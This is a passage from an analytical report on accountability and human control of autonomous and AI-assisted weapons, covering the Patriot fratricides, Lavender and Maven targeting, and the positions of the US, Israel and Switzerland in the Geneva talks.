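Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, reasoning that there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. He considers the recommendation unfair and attributes it to hindsight bias. Central Command told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, said he did not hold the young operators responsible.

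### Operator error, or a system that invited it

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that gives independent advice to the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and almost certainly stopped every one. But two of the American units' 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft.

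The error rate is much lower when measured against the number of friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the batteries shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000. Not every flight came within view of a Patriot radar, but the Board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. Because real missiles are so much rarer than friendly aircraft, a system can misread a friendly aircraft extremely rarely and still be wrong in nearly one launch out of five. Testers who measured only how often the system misread friendly aircraft would have had little reason to worry.

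The Board found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that air-defence systems did not share information as well as people assumed. Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but it was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

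The United States drew a narrower lesson in its 2018 paper. It attributed such failures largely to operators and proposed to prevent them through better training and closer adherence to doctrine.

Good evidence supports the point about training. An Army briefing of July 2003, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), found that Patriot officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the air. The point about following doctrine is much weaker. The crew that shot down the Tornado followed its rules of engagement, and the British board named both those rules and Patriot's firing doctrine as causes. The U.S. Army (2004) listed changes to hardware and software, as well as to tactics, among its postwar improvements. The 2018 paper discusses testing and clear interfaces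 elsewhere, so the United States does not rely on training alone, but the paper does not connect those measures with Patriot.

The Army general responsible for air-defence training asked Hawley's laboratory to explain how crews had come to trust the system so completely. Hawley's answer, in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), centres on automation bias, which he defines as an unwarranted over-reliance on automation. It leads people to monitor the machine less carefully and accept its recommendations without thinking. Hawley traced the crews' bias to decisions others had made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but developers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and operator training did not cover it. The Army also gave inexperienced soldiers key positions in the control stations and drilled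 them in routines. Hawley cautioned against blaming the operators too much, since in one sense they did what the Army had taught them.

Trusting the display was fairly reasonable given what the crew knew, though the word "bias" can suggest a flaw in their reasoning. The display showed a missile, the IFF query had gone unanswered, and they had heard much more about the system's successes than about its failed tests. They had a minute to decide, and the people who had reason to doubt the computer were not part of the crew.

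Giving people a larger role does not reliably solve the problem either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system. The two can work in similar ways, but the Navy trains its crews to rely more on human decisions. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes still shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The system showed the airliner climbing, while the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them.

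But the computer had made their task harder. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes how Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number and assigned the old number to a Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change, and the decision to fire came only four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. Bode and Watts argue that investigators and others blame "human error" for such disasters partly because it seems more appropriate to fault people than to examine the automation.

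These cases give the United States some support in its dispute over human control, since the Vincennes crew had plenty of control and used it badly. They give less support to its claim that training can prepare people to supervise such systems. Hawley once shared that hope, but he now thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, because they cannot stay alert for hours and then understand an emergency in a minute. He still favours highly automated defence against large missile attacks, as long as users accept that the system can be wrong and crews practise on difficult cases. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to Patriot training, but he reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software.

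### The American answer on responsibility

In its 2018 paper, the United States denied that autonomous weapons would let people escape responsibility. It argued that personnel are responsible for their decisions to use force whatever kind of weapon they use, and that the lack of manual control does not create an accountability gap (paragraph 54), because a computer responds to its inputs as people have programmed it to and machines "are not intervening moral agents" (paragraph 55). It added that the commander must make the judgments the law requires, and that operators and their superiors are accountable for how they use the system (paragraph 56).

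The phrase "intervening moral agents" resembles a legal principle for deciding who caused a death. If a man leaves a loaded gun on a table and a visitor uses it to murder someone, the visitor's free choice usually means that the man did not legally cause the death. If the man drops the gun and it goes off, no one else's choice intervenes. The United States treats an autonomous weapon like the dropped gun, however sophisticated its software.

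This rules out blaming the computer, but it does not show that anyone is guilty, because guilt also depends on what a person knew and intended. The man who dropped the gun may have been careless or may have tripped. Paragraph 54 makes people responsible for their "decisions to use force". If Hawley's account of the Navy jet is right, the officer who gave the order had not yet made such a decision.

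The United States could reply that accountability need not mean a criminal conviction, because armed forces can investigate, retrain and dismiss people who have committed no crime. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to several factors. The Navy relieved the ship's captain of his post the following month, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, though officials declined to specify any other steps they had taken to hold people accountable. Such discipline is real accountability, but the armed forces decide how much to impose and how much to tell the public.

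### Harm without a guilty mind

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who would be responsible if an artificially intelligent weapon did something that people would normally call a war crime. He considered the designers, the commander and the machine, and rejected all three. The designers may have warned users about the weapon's limits, and they cannot control what it does once it makes its own choices. Blaming the commander is unfair if their orders do not determine which targets the weapon attacks. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Because Sparrow thought that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

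Sparrow was thinking of machines that would choose for reasons of their own. Patriot in 2003 applied criteria that people had written, and the Tornado happened to meet them. The United States denies that machines are moral agents, and for weapons of this kind, at least, that is therefore a fairly good reply to Sparrow.

Criminal lawyers have reached a similar conclusion without assuming that the machine makes choices. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued in 2016 that an autonomous weapon could do something that looks like a war crime even though no one had acted intentionally or recklessly. War crimes generally require a guilty state of mind. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, the accused must usually have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events.

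The Patriot incidents do not test this argument directly, because shooting down an allied aircraft by mistake is not normally a war crime. But if the aircraft descending without a working IFF had been an airliner, and everything else had happened the same way, the crew would have killed civilians believing they were stopping a missile. The people who wrote the broad criteria, sent the battery into action without its communications equipment or left false alarms out of the training would all have contributed. On these facts, none of them would have meant to kill civilians or known that they were about to.

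Recklessness would cover some cases that intent does not. A reckless person knowingly takes a serious risk without good reason. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, although the Rome Statute's usual rule appears to require more. A commander who had read that a weapon often mistakes airliners for missiles, and still set it to automatic near a busy airport, could be guilty under this standard.

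The Patriot crew could not have been reckless, because they did not know that the display was likely to be wrong. Automation bias makes recklessness harder to prove in general, because the more an army convinces its operators that a system is reliable, the less often they knowingly take a risk by trusting it. Some officials did know about the failed tests, but they were far from the battery and had no part in the decision to fire.

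### Command responsibility as a model of control

In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer, proposes a standard that does not depend on what the operator knew. He accepts the phrase "meaningful human control", which his government rejects, and defines it as the control a commander needs to command responsibly. Commanders do not aim every rifle, but the law holds them responsible because they plan operations, train their troops, set limits on the use of force and deal with violations.

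A weapon would meet Miller's standard if commanders could understand its abilities and limits and explain them to their forces, restrict at least where and when it operates, and find out why it did something unexpected. Further controls would depend on the weapon and the place. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that mistakes civilian objects for tanks slightly more often than a person would. Its commander could use it only on stretches of road far from towns, at hours with little traffic, and put up roadblocks. Closer to a town, the commander might need to mark buildings that it must not fire on, or have a person supervise it. With a supervisor, the commander might also need to decide in advance whether the weapon should stop attacking if the enemy jams the link between them.

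The legal doctrine behind the proposal makes commanders criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish. Ignorance defeats a charge of recklessness, but under this doctrine it does not excuse commanders who should have known. They must look for information that is reasonably available, and cannot rely on assurances they ought to have doubted. Applied to Patriot, the doctrine would direct attention to the senior officers who could have learned about the tests and told the crews.

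Miller concedes that nobody would be liable the first time a weapon did something truly unforeseeable. He compares this with a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray because of an unexpected fault. He argues that this excuse covers only the first incident, after which the commander would have to investigate and prevent a repetition, and could be criminally liable for failing to do so.

Whether the shoot-down of the Navy jet was foreseeable depends on how broadly the errors are described. In broad terms, Patriot mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile twice in eleven days, so the second error was foreseeable. A defence lawyer would say that each error was the first of its kind, because the Tornado resembled an anti-radar missile, while in the Navy jet's case, by Hawley's account, interference made the system detect a ballistic missile that did not exist. Commanders had also taken a precaution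 between the two incidents. Almost any accident can seem unprecedented if it is described in enough detail, so a court would need a way to decide which similarities should have warned the commander.

The doctrine also presupposes that a subordinate has committed a crime. A machine cannot commit one if, as the United States maintains, it is not a moral agent. If the operators are innocent too, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. Prosecutors could charge the commander directly with an unlawful attack, but they would still have to prove intent or recklessness. Miller's proposal is therefore more convincing as a guide to which weapons a commander should accept, and on what terms, than as a way to convict someone after an accident. It also requires software that investigators can understand. Miller thinks that if investigators could not find out why a weapon had misfired, commanders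 would probably have to restrict its use severely or stop using it.

### Making the state pay

A state can be responsible for a violation even when no individual is guilty of a crime. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, to which the United States is a party, makes a warring state responsible for everything members of its armed forces do and requires it to pay compensation for violations where the case calls for it. In the imagined airliner case, the victims' government would not need to prove which programmer, trainer or officer was most at fault.

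A claimant would have to show that the state had broken the law. Since the United States does not count accidents or malfunctions as violations, it could argue that an honest mistake with a faulty system created no duty to pay. Crootof proposed to address part of this problem with "war torts", which would make states liable for serious violations of the law of war even if nobody had acted wilfully.

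Governments sometimes pay without admitting fault. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the destruction of Flight 655, and in 1996 the two countries settled, with the United States agreeing to compensate the victims' families without accepting legal liability. Such a settlement can help families, but it depends on their government being willing to pursue the case, and it does not oblige an army to find out who left a weapon's known faults out of the training.

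## Israel: human judgement across a weapon's life, and the Lavender system

Israel holds that people exercise judgement over a weapon from the first research to the order to use it, and that a debate about the last seconds before a strike leaves out most of the human role. Its position on autonomous weapons centres on early decisions, like those made long before the Patriot battery in Kuwait fired at the Tornado, when programmers chose the battery's criteria for recognising a missile and trainers decided what its crew would practise.

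Israel has explained this position mainly in short statements to the Geneva talks and in submissions to the United Nations. It has been less open than the United States about its internal rules. *The International Process to Limit Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Antebi, 2018), written for the Israeli research institute INSS, recommended that Israel consider official, public regulation similar to the American policy.

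### What Israel told the Geneva talks

In April 2016 an Israeli diplomat, Maya Yaron, told the expert meeting in Geneva that people would apply judgement throughout a weapon's research, programming, testing, review and approval, and in the decision to use it. In her *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, Yaron (2016) said such weapons would "operate as designed and programmed by humans" and that Israel would expect individuals to answer for unlawful use. In November 2017 Yaron (2017) mainly asked for a careful, incremental approach and a discussion that avoided "apocalyptic scenarios". Antebi reports that in April 2018 Israel also objected to describing autonomous weapons as systems that make decisions by themselves.

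Israel came closest to American doctrine in 2019, when the parties to the CCW met to consider the expert group's August report. Maayan, in *CCW GGE on Emerging Technologies*, told them that autonomous weapons would be "another means to effectuate the intention of commanders and operators". The United States had used almost the same words a year earlier. In its other statements from 2016 to 2024, Israel refers to human judgement but not to carrying out anyone's intention, so the phrase seems to be an addition to its argument rather than the basis for it.

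The two governments also use the phrase differently. The United States treats carrying out the commander's intention as a goal to work towards, while Maayan predicted that weapons would do what people designed them to do. That prediction is too confident, since Patriot was following its programmers' criteria when it misidentified the Tornado as a missile.

Maayan described LAWS as weapons that "do not yet exist", although an Israeli company was already selling Harpy, a radar-hunting drone that its maker calls fully autonomous. Israel may use the term for weapons more independent than Harpy. But Maayan said governments still disagreed on how to characterize LAWS, so it is hard to tell which existing weapons, if any, Israel means its argument to cover.

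### The argument of March 2019

Segev (2019) gave the Geneva group the fullest version of the argument in *Human Element in the use of lethal force*. It starts with the people who develop and acquire a weapon, who determine how it will operate. Segev said they must make sure that its algorithms and technical abilities suit the scenarios and surroundings in which armed forces intend to use it. They must also make sure that its use would be lawful in those circumstances and in the way they authorise. If it would be lawful only in some places or against some targets, they can attach conditions to the approval.

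Responsibility then passes to the person who decides to use the weapon, who must ensure that its use complies with the law. Segev said that, where the law requires it, this person should limit the weapon's operation, for example to a certain perimeter or period.

Suppose engineers test the drone from the earlier example and find that it recognises tanks well in open country but sometimes mistakes a tractor for one. Lawyers approve it only for areas without farming. A commander who wants to use it over the valley must first find out whether anyone farms there, and might then limit the flight to half an hour over the northern half. Each of these people has made a real decision about whom the drone may hit. But once it takes off, it can destroy a vehicle without any further human decision.

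Yaron's 2016 statement shows how the legal part of this process works. A military lawyer has to review a weapon before the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) formally approve the project, and may stay with the project team through development and testing. The lawyer consults operational, technical and health experts and asks three questions:

- whether anyone can use the weapon discriminately;
- whether its designers calculated it to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering;
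- whether it belongs to a category that a treaty binding on Israel, or customary law, specifically prohibits or restricts.

The drone over the valley would probably pass legal review. It can be used discriminately in an empty desert, it kills no more cruelly than other explosives, and no treaty bans it. Passing therefore shows only that the drone has some lawful use. Much of the protection for civilians comes from the limits and recommendations that follow. If the weapon is lawful only within certain limits, the reviewing authority requires the military to write them into the directives that govern its use. The lawyer may also recommend practical measures such as training.

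### Why Israel considers existing law sufficient

In its 2024 submission, Israel wrote that existing international law provides a sufficient legal framework for any future use of LAWS in armed conflict. This conclusion follows from the division of labour that Segev described: reviewers must reject some weapons outright under the rules on weapons, and the rules on attacks bind whoever uses the rest. Because people are involved at every stage, someone always has a duty under existing law. Israel therefore thinks a weapon's legality should be judged by its capabilities together with the setting in which armed forces intend to use it and the human input it will receive.

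Israel also separates the primary rules of IHL, such as the prohibitions on certain weapons and the rules on targeting, from ideas that may help people follow them. It puts control, responsibility, foreseeability, predictability and reliability in the second group. Like the United States, it argues that human control is not an end in itself, and adds that no requirement in international law refers to "human control" over weapons.

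The argument has some merit. An unpredictable weapon fired at a lone warship in mid-ocean may put no civilian at risk. A rule requiring every weapon to be predictable would forbid the attack, even though the rules of distinction and proportionality might allow it.

However, Yaron had said in 2016 that testing aimed to produce a reliable weapon that operates predictably. Israel can want predictable weapons without accepting a legal duty to have them, but without such a duty the safeguard depends on the state that builds the weapon. Yaron thought one could presume that states planning to develop LAWS would have the resources to test them. But tests help only if someone acts on the results, and Patriot's developers did not fully correct the errors that tests revealed.

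The duty to review new weapons is a precedent for the kind of rule Israel resists. It is a precaution that states adopted in the 1977 treaty to help them obey prohibitions on weapons and rules about targets. Israel is not a party to that treaty, but it conducts reviews under binding military directives, and Yaron called such reviews the best instrument a state has for ensuring that it uses only lawful means of warfare. If a treaty can require this precaution, it could also require some minimum of human control. Israel's argument shows that existing law applies at every stage of a weapon's life, which hardly anyone in Geneva denies, but it does not show that the law is enough.

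Israel's legal reasoning matches its interests. Antebi wrote that a country that faces Israel's security threats and makes and exports unmanned weapons has no incentive to accept limits beyond those of existing law. She noted that Iran had not signed the CCW, so a new protocol might bind Israel but not its enemy.

### An attack the designers never saw

The obvious objection is that designers cannot foresee the circumstances of a particular attack, such as which valley a commander will choose or whether a family will be driving through it. Distinction, proportionality and precautions all depend on such facts. A programmer who decides that the drone may strike tanks has not decided whether it may strike a particular tank beside a house.

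Israel answers that the designers need only establish the conditions under which the weapon would be lawful, and that the commander must judge whether those conditions hold in the case at hand. A legal review considers the planned uses and the normal circumstances of use. Yaron said explicitly that it need not foresee unusual applications or misuse outside the purposes for which the military acquired the weapon.

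That is a sensible way to divide the work, and some judgements are better made early. Engineers with months of test data know more about how often a sensor confuses tractors with tanks than a soldier could learn in the seconds before a strike, and they can discuss the problem calmly. The warhead's blast radius and the types of vehicle that match the target profile will be much the same in the field as in the tests.

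Judgements made early in a weapon's life are much less reliable about facts that change. A reviewer can write "no civilians present" into the conditions of use, but someone still has to check, and the answer may be out of date ten minutes after launch. Limits on where and how long the weapon operates help, especially over open sea, where little changes in half an hour. In a town, the time limit needed to keep the commander's judgement current might be so short that the commander could look at the target and decide then.

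The conditions also have to reach the commander in a usable form. An engineer may know that the drone confuses tractors with tanks in low winter sun, while the commander has read only that engineers validated it for "rural terrain". Israel's process would then include human judgement at every stage, but nobody would have put the relevant facts together. Segev's requirement that the person using the weapon answer for its lawful use does not solve this by itself, because that person may not know what to ask. The draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) would require states to ensure, through realistic simulations and training, that commanders and operators understand a weapon's limitations and its likely effects in different circumstances. It also calls for context-appropriate human judgement and control "across the lifecycle", which combines Israel's idea with a phrase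 that Israel had opposed.

Another difficulty is that Yaron's review leaves out unusual circumstances, which an enemy has good reason to create. This is why the Pentagon's rules require testing against an adaptive opponent. If the enemy parks its tanks among tractors, the drone is no longer in the circumstances the Israeli reviewer considered normal, and the protection depends on a commander noticing the change.

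Exports divide these decisions between countries. Antebi lists China, India, Turkey and Azerbaijan among the countries that, according to foreign sources, have bought Israeli loitering munitions. Israeli engineers and officers may have designed and tested the weapon, but a foreign commander decides where to launch it, under conditions that another government has set. Azerbaijan reportedly used one such weapon, the Harop, in Nagorno-Karabakh, killing seven people whom Armenian officials described as volunteers. It is not known whether the weapon was operating autonomously.

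In at least one system, Israel has also kept a person in control of the final decision to fire. Antebi wrote in 2018 that Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, could operate with a high degree of autonomy, but that Israel required a person to approve each interception. This is more human control than Segev's argument requires, even though Iron Dome fires at objects rather than people.

### Lavender

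With a decision-support system, a person still has to accept the software's recommendation and order the strike, but that final approval can involve almost no judgement. The best-known evidence of this is Israel's use of one such system, called Lavender, in Gaza. Requiring human approval just before an attack is therefore not enough to ensure human control.

The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) on 3 April 2024. It relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had all served in the war in Gaza and been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. They described a program designed to mark suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential targets for bombing. The program marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war.

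According to these sources, the military gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence or check thoroughly why the program had marked someone. One source described the staff as a "rubber stamp" and said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers knew that the program made what they regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases. Some of the people it marked had only a loose connection to an armed group, or none. The military often bombed the men it marked at home at night, with their families there, because they were easiest to find at home. Other software, including "Where's Daddy?", reported when they had gone home.

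If the error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were marked by mistake. This is not a count of people killed, since the military did not bomb everyone on the list. The 20-second figure comes from a single source describing his own practice.

The IDF replied in a statement to the Guardian that it directs strikes only at military targets and military operatives and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions. International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* reported that the IDF also denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. The IDF described its systems as information management tools that help analysts gather and analyse intelligence from various sources. The Conversation reported that the military described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

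The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. The military was describing what the software is for, while the officers were describing how people used it under pressure. A database that ranks people by the strength of the evidence against them can be a tool for analysts, but it can also become a source of targets if their superiors tell them to accept its output. The accounts do conflict over the claim that officers treated the output "as if it were a human decision", which the military cannot accept without giving up its denial.

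Nobody outside the military can inspect the system or its records, so the specific figures rest on the six officers' accounts. An investigation carried by the NZ Herald, based on more than a dozen interviews, supports the general picture. In it, some people argued that automation had made it easier to generate large numbers of targets quickly, including low-ranking militants. People familiar with the military's practices also said the military had greatly increased the number of civilian casualties it would accept. Commanders made that decision, and better software would not have reversed it.

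### What twenty seconds can check

An approval step protects people only if the reviewer can find errors that the software missed. The check that +972's source described could find very few. Suppose an officer reviews an invented list of 1,000 names and approves every name not removed. Of the 1,000 names, 100 are wrong, including those of the only 10 women on the list. If the officer removes only the women, 90 of the remaining 990 names are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10 per cent to about 9.1 per cent. If the officer instead reads the intelligence files and catches half of the mistakes, without removing anyone who belongs on the list, 50 of the remaining 950 names are wrong, or about 5.3 per cent.

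More careful checks take longer. In a 2021 book published under a pen name, the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving new targets. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could work through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour a name, the list would take 18,500 hours, or about a month's work for 110 people. That would be difficult for an intelligence service at war, but not impossible for a large army. If the officers' account is right, the checks were short mainly because of choices about how fast to bomb and how many people to assign, rather than because of limits in the technology.

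*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, suggested that the hurried reviews probably came from a mix of automation bias, fatigue, and pressure to approve large numbers of targets. These causes need different remedies, because training may reduce over-reliance on a machine but does little about pressure from superiors who expect a certain number of targets by a deadline.

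Lavender also differs from Patriot in that its error rate was known, whereas the Patriot crew in Kuwait did not know that their display was likely to be wrong. Officers who knew that about one name in ten was wrong, and approved each name after 20 seconds, would find it much harder to call a wrongful death an accident, and the commanders who told them to work that way would find it harder still.

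Lavender is nevertheless not an autonomous weapon. By the officers' own account, it marked people and an officer authorised each bombing. Because the software did not apply force itself, it falls outside the ICRC's definition and the Geneva talks. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* defends Israeli systems on this ground. It argues that existing law requires a human commander, because the legal standard is what a reasonable military commander would do. It also argues that Habsora (the Gospel), a related Israeli system that finds buildings to attack, supports human judgement and does not replace it.

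The legal category depends on whether a person approves the target, however little thought they give it. A carefully limited anti-missile gun therefore counts as an autonomous weapon, while software that lists 37,000 people does not if someone quickly checks each person's sex, even though the software may involve less human judgement about who dies. Boulanin and colleagues would treat a weapon as autonomous if its operator approves its choices without scrutiny. Extending that idea to intelligence software would be difficult, because armies have always worked from lists that someone else compiled, and a rule would have to define how much checking turns a recommendation into a human decision.

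Israel's emphasis on the whole life cycle is useful here because it covers decisions that a debate confined to the final approval would miss. On the officers' account, the decisions that mattered most came well before the 20 seconds: to accept a 10 per cent error rate, to include junior members, to strike people at home, and to stop requiring analysts to look at the raw intelligence. But people made all of these decisions, so the case also shows that the presence of human judgement throughout a system's life is not evidence that the judgement was good.

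In 2025 Israel told the United Nations that military AI should operate within a responsible chain of human command and control, that personnel should use it with appropriate care, and that senior officials should oversee applications with grave consequences. It presented these as widely shared principles and noted that it had endorsed a related American-led declaration. It did not specify how long a person should spend on an approval or what they should look at.

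### Target recommendations in the Iran war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, although many people were working at once and planners had chosen many of the targets long before.

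American commanders relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Users can list targets by type, rank them by importance and pick the unit and munitions for each strike. After an attack, the system can also review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI tools helped leaders to "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

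Anthropic's Claude model was part of this arrangement, but accounts of its role differ. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

On that first day two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, and American records still listed the site as military.

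Early reports blamed people rather than software. In March The Washington Post (2026) attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) wrote that analysts normally build a target list over many years, military lawyers scrutinise it, and reviewers recheck each target in the last day or two before a strike. Here they missed new walls and a separate entrance in the satellite images, and public information about the school. Albergotti argued that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed it.

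The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, later reported that an intelligence analyst had recorded changes at the site years before the strike, but that the note did not reach the people planning it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cited three CNN sources who said that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence. The warnings were built into the platform the Pentagon used to develop targets.

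In the autumn, Bloomberg attributed a larger role to software, according to EconoTimes's summary of its report. Bloomberg's sources were people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said the military's records listed the site under its old label, and Maven's recommended targets for the first day included it. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on proposed target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

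These accounts are compatible. People made the original mistake by failing to update the record, and the software, as far as anyone has reported, passed the mistake on faster than people checked it. Nobody has reported that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is very likely true, but a person looking at the same outdated label had little chance of catching the error.

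The school is also a hard case for Israel's view of early judgement, although the targeting was American. Analysts were right when they first judged the site to be military, and lawyers had reviewed the list, but the facts then changed. The warnings to recheck old intelligence, which worked much like Segev's conditions of use, protected nobody once officials decided they were too rushed to follow them.

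*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) examined Maven's use from its early days in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm or improved targeting. A rise in deaths after the military adopted a system does not prove that the system caused it, because commanders may have attacked more often or under looser rules, but it is a reason not to assume that AI recommendations have made American strikes more accurate overall. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that armed forces were using these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

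The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike on the school was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. A prosecutor would have to prove a guilty state of mind, so much would depend on who had seen the warnings and what they did next. The Pentagon's inquiry may have established this. In October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth when the Pentagon would release it, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. A month after the elections, the Pentagon does not appear to have published it.

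## Switzerland: human intent as a test of which weapons to prohibit

Israel argues that existing law is sufficient because people exercise judgement at every stage of a weapon's life. Switzerland also starts from existing law and expects human control at every stage, but it wants states to agree on new prohibitions, one of which it defines by intent. In May 2024 it told the United Nations that it supported an instrument prohibiting autonomous weapons that cannot carry out their operator's or commander's intent reliably or predictably enough.

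### Starting from what the law asks of people

Switzerland called its method "compliance-based" in a working paper for the Geneva talks of November 2017. Reaching Critical Will lists the paper in *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes the paper's definition of autonomous weapons, which covers weapons that can do tasks regulated by international humanitarian law "in partial or full replacement of a human", notably in targeting.

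The method is to start with the tasks that the law gives people in an attack, then ask which of them the weapon would perform and what people must still do for the attack to be lawful. A commander who sends a drone to hunt tanks over a valley is responsible for telling tanks from tractors, weighing the expected harm to civilians and calling off the attack if a crew surrenders. The drone's sensors may recognise tanks well enough, but they cannot weigh the harm, so the commander has to do that before launch. Someone also needs a way to stop the drone if a crew surrenders. Over open sea, with no civilians nearby, the same method might require much less of people.

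The web page *Conventional weapons*, from the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), treats compliance with international law as the starting point for evaluating autonomous weapons. It says that governments most need to clarify what type and quality of human control the law requires. A Swiss report of August 2020, included in the ICRC's *Switzerland, Voluntary Report on Implementation of IHL*, expressed no doubt that the law applies to new weapons. The difficulty it described was how armed forces could use these weapons lawfully.

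The Swiss foreign-policy think tank foraus found this too cautious. It argued that the drafters of IHL had not foreseen a machine that goes wrong and commits what would otherwise be a war crime, and that nobody might be criminally responsible in such a case. The compliance-based approach addresses weapons that are likely to go wrong, since nobody could lawfully rely on them. It is less useful when a generally dependable weapon fails once, as the difficulty of assigning blame for the Patriot shoot-downs shows.

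In 2020 Switzerland also submitted a commentary on how to put the 11 guiding principles into practice. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Arms Control and Disarmament Strategy 2022–2025* (2022), the Swiss position that year was that an autonomous weapon would be unlawful if nobody could reasonably predict its outcomes or limit its effects as IHL requires, or if armed forces could not use it lawfully for some other reason. The council, Switzerland's cabinet, added that such a weapon would fail the army's legal review and make little military sense.

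By February 2022 the council had reworded the demand for predictable outcomes around the intent of an operator or commander. The new wording addresses outcomes that are predictable but unintended, which the old wording missed. If tests show that a drone destroys one tractor for every nine tanks, and this ratio hardly varies, its outcomes are predictable in the aggregate, even though no commander wanted the tractors destroyed.

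### From a declaration to a prohibition

Switzerland did not want a ban when it wrote the 2017 paper. Swissinfo's *What's to be done about killer robots?* reported that two members of parliament, Chantal Galladé and Beat Flach, had urged the government to seek one and the Federal Council had turned both down. Didier Burkhalter, then foreign minister, wanted the Geneva talks to clarify all the issues first. Stop Killer Robots (2017) published an English text of a parliamentary motion that sought to prohibit weapons that make life-and-death decisions fully autonomously. The motion was quite narrow, excluding remotely piloted drones and vehicles that only navigate by themselves.

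According to foraus, the government worried that a "premature" ban might cover systems that help to prevent collateral damage. Sabrina Dallafior, the Swiss disarmament ambassador, said in 2018 that desirable autonomy could include weapons so precise that they caused no civilian casualties. The following year she told the newspaper Le Temps, in remarks that Eurasia Review carried, that a strict prohibition could look attractive but "we do not know exactly what should be prohibited".

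Switzerland therefore preferred a political declaration, which states commitments that are not legally binding. In March 2019 it called this "the most promising way forward", as Swissinfo reported, and said the declaration should rule out using any weapon without appropriate human control. Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities CCW November 2019* (2020) still listed Switzerland, Ireland and Italy among a handful of states that supported a declaration. By then, about 30 states had called for a ban, while Russia and the United States opposed even political measures.

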